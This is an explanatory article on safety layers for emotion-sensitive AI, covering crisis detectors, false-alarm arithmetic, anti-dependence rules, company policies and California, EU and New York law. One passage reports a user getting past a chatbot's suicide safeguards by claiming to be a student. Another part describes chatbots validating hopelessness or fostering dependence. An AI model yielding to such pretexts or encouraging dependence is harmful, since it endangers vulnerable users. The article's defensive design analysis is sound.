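# Safety layers in emotion-sensitive AI: enforcing rules, detecting anomalies and blocking risky responses

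## What emotion-sensitive systems do and where the safety layer sits

An emotion-sensitive system is an AI system that estimates a person's emotional state and adapts its behaviour to it. Examples include companion chatbots, mental-health apps, tutoring programs that respond to frustration, and therapy programs that adjust their intensity to a patient's fear. The computer scientist Rosalind Picard named the research field behind them, affective computing, in 1997. These systems act on a guess about someone's feelings, often when that person is upset, so developers add a safety layer. Its components monitor the system and can restrict or replace its responses, or escalate a case by passing it to a person or service outside the automated conversation.

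### The loop in a chatbot, a tutor and a therapy program

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives a sample exchange in which a user says they like talking to the chatbot more than to real people. The chatbot thanks the user, says it is there to supplement other people, not replace them, and asks what makes these conversations feel easier.

That exchange illustrates what Schlicher, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Emotionally adaptive support*, call a closed loop. The system senses something, here only typed text. It then estimates the user's state: the remark could be a passing compliment, a sign of loneliness, or a sign of emotional reliance, which means depending on an AI system for emotional support in a way that harms the user or displaces human relationships. It chooses an action, such as accepting the compliment, encouraging human contact or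 offering a helpline, and puts it into words. The user's next message shows the reaction and becomes new input. The system's policy is the written or learned rule it uses to choose each action. In a chatbot, a single language model usually handles the estimate, the choice and the wording together, so these steps are harder to separate in the software than in a description.

In a tutor, detecting an emotion is more clearly separate from responding to it. Affective tutors typically respond to frustration with a hint, an easier problem or encouragement, according to *A Comprehensive Review of AI-based Intelligent Tutoring Systems* (2025). *MathBuddy* (Kar, Böss and colleagues, 2025) describes a mathematics tutor that analyzes the student's last message and, through a webcam, the student's face. It classifies each as positive, neutral or negative, then combines the results, favoring any non-neutral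 result over a neutral one. The tutor challenges the student if the combined result is positive and motivates them if it is negative.

Exposure therapy, which treats a phobia by bringing the patient gradually closer to the feared thing, can use the same loop without conversation. In *Personalizing Exposure Therapy via Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoudi-Nejad, Guzdial and Boulanger (2025) put 22 volunteers without a spider phobia in virtual reality with a spider that had six adjustable attributes, including size, closeness and movement. A program converted each volunteer's skin conductance into an anxiety score from 0 to 10, compared it with a target like one a therapist would set, and changed one attribute by one step. Its reward was 1 when anxiety matched the target and fell as anxiety moved further away, so it learned by trial and error which changes affected that person's anxiety. When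 the target was high anxiety, the program came closer to it than a version with fixed rules did. The experiment did not test whether the program reduced anyone's fear.

The spider program sometimes frightens its user on purpose, so a safety layer there has to compare the user's distress with the level the treatment calls for. It cannot treat rising distress as a fault in itself, as a designer of companion chatbots might.

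### Where a check can stand

A safety component can intervene before the system chooses what to do. Areias, Botelho and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Governance for Generative AI Mental Health Support*, placed three parts in front of a chatbot's language model. A small classifier examines each user message and all earlier ones, and sorts the message as safe, self-harm or harm to others. If the classifier flags the message, a slower reasoning model checks for false alarms such as metaphor, exaggeration or talk of a past crisis. If that model confirms the risk, the software adds a clinical protocol to the language model's instructions to guide the reply. In a system with a fixed set of actions, a shield plays a similar role by removing unsafe actions before the policy chooses among the rest. The spider program's limit of one small change at a time also restricts the available actions.

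A gate between choice and expression controls whether a freely generated reply may be produced or shown. *Scalable Oversight for AI in Mental Health* (Scult, Havlik and colleagues, 2026) describes one in a coaching tool that clients had used between therapy sessions, in 352,649 conversations. Two language models receive each client message at the same time. One drafts the coach's reply while the other checks for signs of suicidal thinking, psychosis, partner violence or a medical emergency. If it finds none, the client gets the reply. At the highest level of concern, the software pauses the conversation, displays crisis resources and notifies the client's therapist.

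However, this safety model checks the client's message, not the coach's reply, so a bad reply to an unremarkable message could get through. Catching such a reply requires checks on the reply itself, such as the four that two clinical psychology trainees wrote for *From Clinical Judgment to Checkable Rules* (2026). These cover crisis resources, referral, limits on medication advice, and avoiding inappropriate reinforcement.

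Other components work after the reply has gone out. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, runs a classifier over active conversations on its website. When the classifier detects possible suicidal thinking, or fiction centred on it, a banner with helplines appears alongside the chat. Scult and colleagues have another language model score every conversation after it ends, and clinicians review a sample weighted towards safety events, low scores and unusually long exchanges.

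Some patterns appear only across conversations. A request that seems harmless on Thursday may mean something else given what the user wrote on Monday. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes "safety summaries", short factual notes that carry such context from one conversation to another. OpenAI keeps them for a limited time and uses them only when there is a serious safety concern.

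*Significant Other AI* (Park, 2026) proposes a component that would cover several of these positions. The paper sketches an AI companion meant to take on some functions of a partner or close confidant, which would keep a long memory of the user's life and start conversations unprompted. The companion's "Safety & Boundary Module" would approve, modify or suppress every candidate action. The module would also track how often, how intensely and how exclusively a person uses the system, limit unprompted contact, remind the user that the companion is not human, and refer them to human help.

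The design has no test results, and its hardest part is still undefined. To act on dependency, the module needs a line between healthy and unhealthy use, but Park lists the point at which supportive reliance becomes dependency as an open research question. Two of the architecture's aims are also in tension. Park wants the interface to keep a consistent persona because consistency helps attachment form, but assigns another module to detect when attachment has gone too far.

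### Training, components and company procedures

A chatbot trained to respond well to a person in distress can do so without a safety layer. *AI and Suicide Prevention* (Saltz and Leibowicz, 2026), a primer for the nonprofit Partnership on AI, separates what developers train into the model from what they build into the product and from the policies that govern human and automated review. Anthropic's arrangements fit this scheme fairly well. The company trains Claude by rewarding appropriate answers and gives it a system prompt, a standing set of instructions that precedes every conversation. The classifier and banner sit outside the model. Anthropic's protocol for suicide and self-harm risk also includes procedures for staff to follow when a user or a third party reports a concern that the automated detection did not raise. OpenAI acts outside the chat too, by sending safety notifications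 to the parents of teenage users.

The distinction matters because trained-in behaviour varies between models. Areias and colleagues ran simulated patients against two language models and had psychologists rate the responses at the point where risk appeared. Without the external layer, the estimated chance of a proper escalation was 63% for GPT-5-chat and 28% for Qwen3.5-27B, an openly available model. With the layer, it was near 88% for both. The patients were simulated and the company developing the layer ran the study, but the comparison suggests that an external layer can make up for much of a weaker model's shortfall.

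Developers still have reason to train the model itself. *Beyond Simulations* (2026), which combined benchmark tests with an audit of 20,000 real conversations, argues that developers should pair suitable training with independent detection because keyword filters and stock crisis scripts fail when a user shows risk in subtle ways. If an external detector misses a problem, the user gets whatever the model would have written without it.

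### Acute, gradual and technical harm

Acute harm occurs when a system mishandles a crisis, for example by overlooking a disclosure of suicidal intent or supplying dangerous information. The exchange may last a few messages, and most of the components above are designed for such exchanges.

Some harm builds gradually, with no single moment for a safety layer to detect. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026) catalogues harms linked to AI companions. Negative emotions were the most frequent, with 37 instances, and dependency was the most frequent of the harms concerning the relationship itself, with 19. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026) draws its categories from social media commentary, where people describe withdrawal symptoms, isolation, and delusions that a chatbot's steady validation made worse. These counts and accounts are weak evidence of how common the harms are among all users. But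 a filter that checks single messages is the wrong tool for gradual harm, because each reply may look kind and harmless.

Technical harm begins with a failed sensor or a misread emotion. *Multimodal Sensing-Enabled Large Language Models for Automated Emotional Regulation* (Yu, Ge and colleagues, 2025) describes how masks and poor lighting interfere with cameras, background noise degrades voice analysis, and movement corrupts skin and heart readings. Even a clean signal can be misread, because bodily arousal may come from fear, excitement, exercise or coffee.

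A system's defaults determine how it responds to a bad reading. MathBuddy's face detector reports "neutral" when it finds no face, so its output is the same for a calm student and for one who has left the room. Kar and colleagues say in one place that a neutral reading triggers a challenge and in another that it triggers motivation. In a tutor, a bad reading can lead to a poorly chosen exercise. In an exposure program for fear of spiders, a loose electrode that produced a falsely calm reading could lead the software to bring the spider closer to someone already terrified. Mahmoudi-Nejad and colleagues had their program stop automatically at maximum anxiety, but that protection relies on the same sensor. In *VRSPi*, Wriessnegger, Kiatthaveephong and colleagues (2026) used brain signals and heart rate to adjust a similar program, and they recommend cautious thresholds and a way for the clinician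 to override it. *A Predictive and Adaptive Virtual Exposure Framework for Spider Fear* notes that the field has not standardised its markers of fear, so there is no agreed threshold to use.

### Counting hits and false alarms

Four numbers help evaluate a detector. Recall, also called sensitivity, is the share of truly risky cases that it flags. The false positive rate is the share of harmless cases that it flags. Precision is the share of flagged cases that are truly risky. The base rate is the share of all cases that are truly risky, which depends on the population rather than the detector.

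Areias and colleagues report a recall of 92% and a false positive rate of 15% for whole conversations. Precision was also 92%, but about two thirds of their test conversations were risky. Risky conversations are much rarer in ordinary use. OpenAI estimates that around 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. The table applies the same recall and false positive rate to 100,000 hypothetical conversations, of which 0.15% are risky.

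| | Risky | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 138 | 14,978 | 15,116 |
| Not flagged | 12 | 84,872 | 84,884 |
| Total | 150 | 99,850 | 100,000 |

Recall is still 92%, but precision has dropped below 1%, so there are more than a hundred false alarms for every real case. This probably overstates the false alarms in everyday use, because the harmless test conversations were based on mental-health narratives and were easy to mistake for risky ones. On a separate set of single prompts, the same detector had a recall of 88% and a false positive rate of only 2%. At the hypothetical base rate, that would still mean about 15 false alarms per real case. OpenAI compares this to screening for a rare disease, where even a very accurate test can flag more healthy people than sick ones.

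How much this matters depends on what a flag triggers. Showing fifteen unnecessary helpline banners is a small nuisance, but needlessly interrupting fifteen conversations and messaging a therapist each time is much worse.

### Why emotional settings are hard

Nobody can look up what a person felt, so an emotion detector can't be checked the way a credit-card fraud detector can once the fraudulent payments are known. MathBuddy's estimates matched the participants' own labels 60% of the time. Experts also disagree about when risk begins, so a safety layer that must act at the right moment has no exact point to aim for. When at least two of the psychologists working with Areias and colleagues found risk in a conversation, they placed its start at the same message in 61% of cases and more than one turn apart in 25%.

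The system also changes the state that it measures. In the coaching tool, 62% of conversations ended with the client using more positive or hopeful language than at the start. This could reflect good coaching or the effect of an agreeable listener. Clinicians reviewing the tool found it siding with clients against other people in their lives when it should have helped them examine the conflict. A user's improving mood is therefore weak evidence that the replies were sound. OpenAI has also acknowledged that its safeguards can weaken in long conversations, where the system has had the most influence on the person.

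Blocking a response can cause harm, as can failing to block one. The coaching tool's safety model at first interrupted conversations with people who had panic-like symptoms and sent them to crisis resources they did not need, until reviewers had the thresholds adjusted. Saltz and Leibowicz argue that cutting off someone in crisis may itself be harmful because it amounts to abandoning them. Setting every threshold as low as possible therefore only shifts the risk to the people whom the system interrupts.

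## Turning well-being principles into enforceable rules

Developers usually start from a principle such as "protect the user's well-being" or "do not foster dependence", which software cannot apply directly. A program needs a condition it can detect and an action to take when the condition holds. The choice of threshold determines which users the system will interrupt and which it will overlook, so developers need to write such decisions down in a form that others can check.

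### From a hazard to a rule

OpenAI follows five steps for sensitive conversations. It maps the types of harm, measures them, asks outside mental-health and safety experts to review its definitions, changes the model and the product, and measures again. Along the way it writes detailed guides to the signs of each kind of conversation and to the replies it does and does not want. Those guides help to train and grade a language model, which can cope with some vagueness. The rules of a safety layer have to be narrower. Here is how a developer might write one for a program that treats fear of spiders in virtual reality:

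1. List the hazards. One is a loose electrode that makes a terrified patient look calm.
2. State each hazard as a condition that the software can observe. It cannot observe "the patient is terrified", but it can observe that the skin-conductance signal has been flat for five seconds.
3. Attach a required, permitted or forbidden action. The software must hold the spider still and may not bring it closer.
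4. Mark the rule as hard or soft. The system may never trade a hard constraint against usefulness, whereas breaking a soft constraint counts as a cost to weigh against other goals. This rule is hard, because a needless pause does little damage. A preference for varying the spider's size gradually could be soft.
5. Set priorities. Holding still outranks reaching the session's target level of anxiety.
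6. Name who may change the rule. The treating clinician might shorten the five seconds for one patient but could not switch the rule off.

The second step causes much of the difficulty because the observable condition is only a proxy for the hazard. Checking for a flat signal detects an electrode that has come off, but not one that has slipped and still gives plausible readings.

Hard constraints can also conflict. Suppose a companion app for teenagers has one that forbids sharing what a user writes and another that requires alerting a parent when the user is in imminent danger. In an emergency, the app has to break one of them. The developer must find this conflict beforehand and write an exception into one of the rules.

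The last step determines whether a rule survives commercial pressure. Saltz and Leibowicz point out that product teams may also have goals such as keeping a conversation going or being liked by the user. A team with those goals should not be able to loosen a safety rule alone. Clinical review helps, but clinicians who rated replies for OpenAI agreed on whether a reply was desirable in only 71–77% of cases. A precise rule will sometimes take one side of a professional disagreement, and whoever maintains it later needs to know the reason for that choice.

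### Three rules against dependence

OpenAI distinguishes healthy engagement from signs of exclusive attachment to the model at the expense of relationships, well-being or obligations. This definition of the hazard is sensible, but most of what it describes happens where the software cannot detect it. A developer could approach the problem with three rules, each covering something different.

The simplest rule limits what the system can say in a reply. When a user says goodbye or mentions plans with other people, the system must not ask the user to stay, act hurt or criticize those people. Testers can check this with a few hundred scripted goodbyes. The rule can be a hard constraint because the forbidden replies do the user no good, but it doesn't catch dependence that develops through consistently kind replies.

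Another rule could require the system to display a reminder after three hours of continuous conversation, telling users to take a break and that they are talking to software. SB 243, the California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (2025), sets this interval for known minors. A timer is enough to enforce the rule, but it may miss someone who returns for twenty minutes every hour through the night, and it will interrupt someone happily drafting a novel. Displaying the reminder also doesn't mean that the user took a break.

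A rule about displacement addresses the harm most directly. If a user says on three separate days in a month that they skipped sleep, work or time with others to use the system, the next suitable reply must raise the pattern and encourage the user to contact a specific person. The system must also stop sending unprompted messages for a week. This could be a soft constraint, since a user in crisis needs other help first. The rule misses users who never mention what they have given up, and its advice is of little use to those who have nobody to contact. The numbers are also arbitrary until someone tests them.

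Most published measurements assess the model's replies. On more than 1,000 difficult conversations showing emotional reliance, OpenAI's automated grader found that an updated GPT-5 model behaved as intended 97% of the time, up from 50% for the previous version. Clinicians reviewing a separate set found 42% fewer undesired answers from the updated model than from the older GPT-4o. Neither evaluation measured whether users became less dependent, which would require following the users themselves.

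### Where rules conflict

A safety layer that retains more of a user's history can protect them better. Earlier suicide attempts and self-harm are the best predictors of future risk, as Saltz and Leibowicz note, but a chatbot usually cannot see that history. Clinicians can ask about it, and they have a duty to break confidentiality when a patient is in imminent danger. Privacy also matters for safety. Some people avoid helplines because they fear involuntary hospitalisation, and if they learn that a chatbot might report them, they may stop confiding in it too, leaving the safety layer with no signs of risk to detect.

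One compromise is a short-lived record kept only for safety, like OpenAI's safety summaries. *Adam's Law* (Eichen and Leong, 2026) describes a stricter approach for children, a new California statute that requires operators to disable persistent conversational memory by default for young users from July 2027. That protects children's privacy, but it would also stop the displacement rule above from working, because the rule needs a month of memory.

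How far a system should override an adult's wishes depends partly on how well anyone can predict suicide, and prediction is poor. Saltz and Leibowicz quote Robert Litman, who co-founded the first suicide prevention center, as saying that of every hundred people at high risk, only three or four die by suicide over the next couple of years. A rule that sent the police to all hundred would mostly reach people who would have survived, and such visits can be dangerous for members of minority groups who face more police violence. But death is irreversible and suicidal states can pass quickly, so a person who refuses help at midnight may be glad of it the next day. Offering help does so little harm that a low threshold makes sense, but overriding a refusal needs much stronger evidence.

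Warmth is harder to regulate because treatment depends on it. Other therapeutic work builds on a trusting relationship, and people disclose more to a listener who does not judge them. But training on human ratings favours agreeable replies, and an agreeable reply to a hopeless person can confirm the hopelessness. Skilled clinicians separate the feeling from the conclusion. They accept that a patient feels like a burden, then ask what evidence there is that the patient is one. A rule can make the same distinction by allowing replies to validate any emotion but not to endorse an unfounded belief. Checking a reply against that rule still takes judgement, and the rule does not prevent reliance on a listener who is both warm and honest.

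Rules on dangerous information are safer when they depend on what users ask for rather than why they say they want it. A nurse, a novelist and a worried parent all have good reasons to ask about suicide, and refusing them can cut off help for someone else. But stated reasons are unreliable. The writer Django Ellenhorn has described getting past a chatbot's safeguards during a period of suicidal thinking by claiming to be a student doing research. The system should therefore always discuss warning signs, treatment and how to support a friend, and never give details that would help someone carry out an attempt, whoever asks. The nurse will sometimes be refused needlessly, but she has other sources. This is one of the clearer cases for a hard constraint.

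### How the large AI companies set their rules

Saltz and Leibowicz compared the public policies of six companies as of February 2026. They caution that the comparison is not a ranking and that public documents provide only partial information.

| Company | Published approach to suicide and self-harm | Age provisions |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (Claude) | Works to reduce agreement with hopeless thoughts; a classifier triggers a crisis banner | 18 and over |
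| DeepSeek | No mention of suicide or self-harm in its terms of use | Refers to each country's law |
| Google (Gemini) | Redirects to crisis resources without continuing the conversation when a prompt is very likely about self-harm | Parental controls for age 13 and under |
| Meta (Llama) | Bans use for self-harm and supplies a classifier that other developers can use to block responses | Separate approach for teenagers |
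| OpenAI (ChatGPT) | Validates feelings, offers calming exercises and directs users to hotlines and professional care | Protections for teenagers |
| xAI (Grok) | Prohibits promoting harm to the user's own life; shares crisis resources, reportedly inconsistently | 13 and over, with a children's mode |

The rules differ most in whether the conversation continues. Google's published rule is the easiest to test, because an outsider can see whether the model keeps responding after a flagged prompt. But clinicians have reasons to object to stopping the conversation abruptly. OpenAI's rule allows a more helpful answer, but testing it means deciding whether a reply was empathetic enough. Meta leaves the decision to developers who build on Llama, so a companion app that uses the model may have a strict filter or none.

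Saltz and Leibowicz knew of no company that passed self-harm cases to the police or directly to human support. OpenAI had said in August 2025 that it might report imminent threats to other people, but that it was not reporting self-harm cases, to respect users' privacy.

The comparison leaves out that Anthropic's protocol covers people who want advice on helping someone else in distress, and that its banner lists services for the user's region. The age column may need revising first. Eichen and Leong explain that the age-check regulations California proposed in May 2026 would not accept a user's own declaration or an age limit in the terms of service.

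### Ong's two pillars and an adaptive tutor

In a school or workplace, one organisation often builds the emotion-sensitive system and another runs it, and each can blame the other when something goes wrong. Company policies usually assume that one firm does both. *An Ethical Framework for Guiding the Development of Affectively-Aware Artificial Intelligence* (Ong, 2021) divides the responsibility between developer and operator. The developer is responsible for "provable beneficence", which means showing that the system's benefits to the people whose emotions it reads outweigh the harms to them. This requires scientifically valid measurement, minimal bias, accuracy on new populations, and openness about the system's limits. The operator, which deploys the system, is responsible for "responsible stewardship". It must set a purpose in advance and keep to it, check whether actual outcomes match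 the intended ones, respect privacy and consent, and train its staff.

A school might install software that detects students' engagement to improve its lessons. Ong warns that teachers could then mark down students who appear inattentive, including those with attention deficits or trouble at home. Access permissions can enforce the principle of a fixed purpose as a hard constraint here, by allowing the engagement score to reach the component that plans lessons but never the gradebook.

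In *Affective Response Categories*, Schmitz-Hübsch, Stasch and colleagues (2022) applied the framework to a planned tutor for safety-critical work. Fifty employees of a research institute did a simulated airspace surveillance task. A webcam tracked how pleasant or unpleasant their expressions looked, and an eye tracker measured their pupils as a sign of arousal. About 36% of participants performed better in a more positive mood and 32% in a more negative one, and both groups did better when calm. The remaining 32% showed no clear link between emotion and performance.

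Beneficence is hard to apply to the group that did better in a negative mood. A tutor designed only to improve performance would try to make these people feel worse, and Schmitz-Hübsch and colleagues suggest that criticism or pressure might suit them. They acknowledge a conflict with the principle that such systems should tend to produce positive feelings, but count better performance as a benefit. Their evidence does not yet justify worsening someone's mood to improve performance. They note that the study found correlations, so it cannot show that a worse mood caused better work. It also measured performance on the task, not learning. Until an experiment shows a causal benefit, a developer would do better to forbid the tutor from deliberately lowering anyone's mood.

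Overall accuracy cannot rule out bias, yet they also conclude that their expression software cannot be biased, because it reached 90.1% accuracy on a varied set of posed faces. Ong cites a comparison in which two commercial systems rated African American sportsmen's expressions as more negative than white sportsmen's, even after accounting for how much they smiled. A rule on bias therefore has to set a separate limit for each group.

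Because the tutor was at an early stage, Schmitz-Hübsch and colleagues concentrated on beneficence and left most of stewardship to the tutor's future operators. That follows Ong's division, but some stewardship has to begin in the design. An employer can later use a stored record of each trainee's moods to decide who is fit for the job, unless the tutor deletes the record after each session.

### What the law requires

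In the European Union, such a tutor might be illegal. The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, prohibits AI systems that infer people's emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. Under the European Commission's guidelines, the ban covers emotions inferred from biometric data such as faces and voices, so it applies to a tutor that watches students' faces through a webcam but not to one that analyzes only typed answers. Lawyers would have to decide whether training power-plant operators counts as a safety reason, because a program can't make that judgment.

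California's SB 243 regulates the conversation itself. Since January 1, 2026, it has applied to chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship across interactions, a definition that Eichen and Leong expect to capture some general-purpose chatbots. Operators must maintain and publish a protocol for preventing "suicidal ideation, suicide, or self-harm content", and must refer users who express such thoughts to crisis services. A caring reply that asks about suicidal thoughts could count as suicidal ideation content, a term the California Legislature did not define, so a cautious operator might block the replies that clinicians want.

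From July 2027, operators must also report each year how many crisis referrals they issued. Software can count these easily, but the total is a poor measure of how well a system detects crises, because false alarms raise it and missed crises lower it.

Governor Gavin Newsom signed Adam's Law, SB 1119, on September 10, 2026. It takes effect on January 1, 2027, with most duties starting on July 1, and replaces SB 243's provisions for minors. Operators will have to determine each user's age or give everyone the protections meant for children. Phone operating systems and app stores will give apps each user's age bracket, so part of this duty is easy to program. According to the legislative digest published by CalMatters (2026), operators must also assess the risks to minors before releasing a new or substantially modified chatbot and submit to independent audits, whose results the lead auditor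 certifies under penalty of perjury.

Accounts of the crisis rule differ. Lecher (2026), in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*, reports that operators must alert parents when a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm. Eichen and Leong, writing for a law firm, say that an operator that finds a credible and imminent threat must either alert a linked parent or offer the child a direct route to the US crisis line, 988, or a similar service. The difference matters for a teenager who is afraid of a parent, since only Eichen and Leong's version lets the operator offer help without telling the family.

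How much access children should keep has also been contentious. According to a California Legislature analysis, Newsom objected to an earlier bill, AB 1064, because he considered its restrictions on conversational AI too broad. Adam's Law still allows children to use companion chatbots, but under tighter conditions.

New York's companion law, in effect since November 2025, also requires a protocol for suicidal thoughts, and it applies the three-hour reminder to adults as well as children. China's internet regulator went further in its December 2025 draft rules for human-like interactive AI, which would require a human to take over the conversation when a user explicitly raises suicide and a reminder to appear after two hours of continuous use.

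The technical standard IEEE 7014 (IEEE, 2024), on emulated empathy, sets out ethical considerations for designing and using systems that recognise or simulate emotion. It can guide an organisation's risk assessment, but developers still have to write the rules' conditions and actions themselves.

The duties differ widely in how directly a developer can turn them into code:

| Duty | What software can carry out | What still needs judgement |
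|---|---|---|
| Break reminder every three hours | All of it, with a timer | What counts as one continuous conversation |
| Memory off by default for children | The setting | The user's age, if no reliable signal exists |
| Referral to crisis services | Displaying the referral | Whether the user has expressed suicidal thoughts |
| Parent alert or direct route to 988 | Sending the alert or opening the route | Whether a threat is credible and imminent |
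| No emotion inference at work or school (EU) | Turning the feature off | Whether a medical or safety exception applies |
| No suggestion that a licensed health professional wrote the output | Blocking explicit claims | Whether wording or a persona implies it |
| Assessment of severe psychological harm to children | Collecting test results | Nearly everything else |

The duty concerning licensed professionals comes from another California law, AB 489. Epstein Becker Green's *Novel AI Laws Target Companion AI and Mental Health* explains that the law covers implied claims as well as stated ones, so a list of banned phrases would not be enough.

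California's SB 243 specifies fairly exactly what operators must do in a crisis, but is much less specific about when they must do it. It requires them to use "evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal ideation" but doesn't specify a method, a minimum recall or an acceptable rate of false alarms. Two companies could display the same hotline number and follow the same written protocol, yet one might detect twice as many of the people who need the hotline.

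## Estimating the user's emotional state and risk

A safety layer may need three separate estimates, because an emotion score alone may not reliably measure suicidal thinking. Expressed emotion is what a person shows, such as a frown, a shaky voice or an angry sentence. Underlying distress is how bad the person feels, which may last for weeks and show only now and then. Risk of harm is the chance that the person will hurt themselves or someone else.

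Expressed emotion, distress and risk of self-harm can each be high while the others are low. A viewer crying at a sad film expresses strong emotion but is in no trouble. A widower can be in deep distress without any thought of harming himself, and someone in real danger may write calm, polite messages. *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (Chatterjee, 2026) reported on a 29-year-old woman who died after confiding suicidal thoughts to the chatbot. She had kept those thoughts from her therapist, her parents and her best friend, who could see her face and hear her voice.

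Each estimate also needs a different kind of check. Researchers can compare a reading of expression with other people's labels, but they need the person's own account or a clinical interview to check for distress, and a clinician's judgement or knowledge of what happened later to check for risk. An accuracy figure for one estimate is therefore weak evidence of how accurate the other two are. *Faking It Isn't Making It* (Dawel, Krumhuber and Palermo, 2025) criticises a similar confusion in research on faces, where studies of how observers react to an expression are treated as studies of whether observers can tell what someone feels.

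### Words and voices

Text is the most useful signal for risk because people can state an intention such as "I plan to hurt myself" in words, but can't express it through tone of voice or facial movement alone. Text also carries some information about feelings. *Emotionally-Aware Agents for Dispute Resolution* (2025) compared the emotions that software recognised in typed disputes with the participants' own reports, then used the recognised emotions to predict how each person felt about the outcome. However, people in a dispute usually want the other side to know that they are angry, while someone in a crisis may be hiding their feelings.

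Voice adds pitch, pace and pauses, but naming an emotion from natural speech is still hard. *MEDUSA* (2025) describes the winning system in a challenge to sort natural recordings into eight categories, including fear, sadness and contempt. The system was right 43% of the time, compared with 12.5% for random guessing. Overall accuracy can hide poor results on particular emotions. *Lessons Learnt* (2025), which used recordings from the same challenge, lists a baseline model with an accuracy of 47.5% but a macro-F1 of 0.33. F1 combines precision and recall into one number from 0 to 1. Macro-F1 averages it across the emotions with equal weight, so a model can't make up for missing rare emotions by doing well on common ones.

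Human listeners also struggle to identify emotions from speech. *Benchmarking Open-Source Speech Emotion Recognition in Naturalistic Mandarin Spine Clinic Consultations* (2026) measured how well raters agreed on the emotions in recordings of 65 patients and relatives, using kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. The raters agreed fairly well on happiness (0.76), much less on sadness (0.32), and barely more than chance on fear (0.08) or surprise (0.01). If raters can't agree on which speakers sound afraid, nobody can establish whether a model has correctly detected fear.

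In the same study, three speech models had an average per-class accuracy of 85–87%. This kind of score usually treats each emotion as a separate yes-or-no question, so a model gets credit for every happy recording that it doesn't label as fear. With six emotions, naming the wrong one makes only two of the six answers wrong. If the study calculated its scores this way, 87% corresponds to naming the right emotion in about 62% of recordings.

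### The dispute over faces

Models that classify facial expressions can reach 96.8% accuracy, according to *Why Robots Are Bad at Detecting Their Mistakes* (2025), but they learn from extreme, textbook expressions that are rare in everyday life. Researchers also disagree about whether a face shows what someone feels at all. *Emotional expressions reconsidered* (Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues, 2019), a large review, concluded that facial movements do not correspond one-to-one with emotions. For example, people may scowl when they are angry or when they are concentrating.

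In *Do Emotions Result in their Predicted Facial Expressions?*, Durán and Fernández-Dols (2021) pooled studies of six basic emotions. The average effect size for an emotion occurring with its full predicted expression was 0.13, and including partial expressions raised it to 0.23. The intensity of the reported feeling correlated with the intensity of the expression at 0.30 on average. Durán and Fernández-Dols concluded that the emotions do not reliably produce the predicted expressions. A published reply, *Emotions do reliably co-occur with predicted facial signals* (2023), drew the opposite conclusion from the same numbers, because the association is larger than most effects in social psychology. It also objected to the omission of some studies.

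Both sides have a point, but the sceptics' point matters more for a safety layer. A correlation of 0.30 means that expression accounts for about 9% of the variation in reported feeling. A correlation this weak can reveal a pattern across hundreds of people, but it is a poor basis for deciding whether one user is all right.

In newer experiments, how well facial expressions match reported feelings varies with the emotion and the person. Choi, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Divergence between facial expressions and self-reported emotions*, showed video clips to 148 Korean adults, scored their facial expressions with commercial software and asked what they had felt. The correlation between expression and reported feeling was 0.43 for joy, 0.28 for anxiety and 0.14 for sadness, the last too small to distinguish from zero. In the anxiety clips, the correlation held for men but not for women,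 although women reported more fear and showed stronger negative expressions. *Emotional contagion in dyadic online video conferences* found a similar mismatch in video calls. Speakers reported clearly different levels of anger and sadness between conditions, but measurements of anger and sadness in their faces did not differ.

In the Korean experiment, the software's ratings of expressions agreed moderately or well with a human rater's, so misread faces can't be the whole explanation. But it did misclassify eyebrow shape or makeup as sadness, naturally large eyes as fear, and the resting shape of some people's lips as disgust. Choi and colleagues found these errors by hand and excluded the affected participants, which a commercial app is unlikely to do. They also admitted only participants with low depression and anxiety scores, so the results may not apply to the users who most need a safety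 layer.

In *How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures*, a study of 45,231 facial reactions to videos, largely in North America, Europe and Japan, culture affected the strength of an expression more than its basic form. Facial expressions predicted at least 12 dimensions of what people said they felt. Many facial movements differed in intensity in Japan but represented similar experiences. A single intensity threshold for all countries could therefore miss distress in one country and exaggerate it in another.

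Models have become good at judging what observers see in a face. *Parsed Text Understates Vision-Language Models* (Hallmen, Deuser and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven models on 2,500 portraits that four psychology experts had rated for 40 emotions. On the five emotions where the experts agreed most, average agreement between two experts was 0.47 (weighted kappa). The models averaged 0.43 when they wrote out their ratings and 0.55 when the researchers asked about one emotion at a time and recorded the probability the model gave to "yes". With this second method, all eleven models agreed with an individual expert better than another expert did. Developers can use it in a safety layer, because a probability preserves weak evidence that a written list leaves out.

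The portraits are AI-generated and show no real person's feelings, so the scores measure only agreement about appearance. Even the experts agreed little, scoring 0.20 over all 40 emotions.

### Body signals and confident labels

Heart rate and skin conductance can't be used to distinguish fear from excitement, and they vary widely between people. Yu and colleagues note that resting heart-rate variability can differ by a factor of two between healthy adults. They suggest recording each user during a few minutes of neutral tasks and then measuring departures from that baseline. This helps, but if a user is already distressed during setup, the baseline will include that distress. Most training datasets also label momentary reactions such as anger or joy, rather than a gloomy mood that lasts for a month. Phones can provide longer records of movement and communication, but those have gaps whenever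 someone leaves the phone at home.

What someone feels can remain uncertain even when a model reports high confidence. *Who Determines the Meaning of an Emotion?* (Inoshita, 2026) separates disagreement about a label into real differences among observers and error from asking too few of them. If 60% of all possible observers would call a message sad and 40% would call it tired, asking more observers gives a better estimate of that split but does not remove the disagreement. A model that reports "sad" with 95% confidence may have learned only which label most observers would choose, which may differ from what the writer meant.

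Inoshita concludes from this that the person having the emotion should have the final word on its meaning. The conclusion also rests on an explicit ethical premise that nobody should treat a system as the authority on something it cannot recover. This is a good argument for a safety layer to ask users how they feel and accept their corrections, but it applies less well to risk. If a user says "I'm not sad, just tired," the system should change the emotion label but not discard a suicidal plan the user described ten minutes earlier.

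### Rare risks and false alarms

A short formula gives a detector's precision at any base rate. Suppose 1 message in 1,000 is truly risky, and a detector has a recall of 95% and a false positive rate of 1%. Its precision is

(recall × base rate) ÷ (recall × base rate + false positive rate × (1 − base rate)).

Of 100,000 messages, 100 are risky, and the detector flags 95 of them. It also wrongly flags 1% of the other 99,900, or 999 messages. Only 95 of its 1,094 flags are correct, a precision of about 9%.

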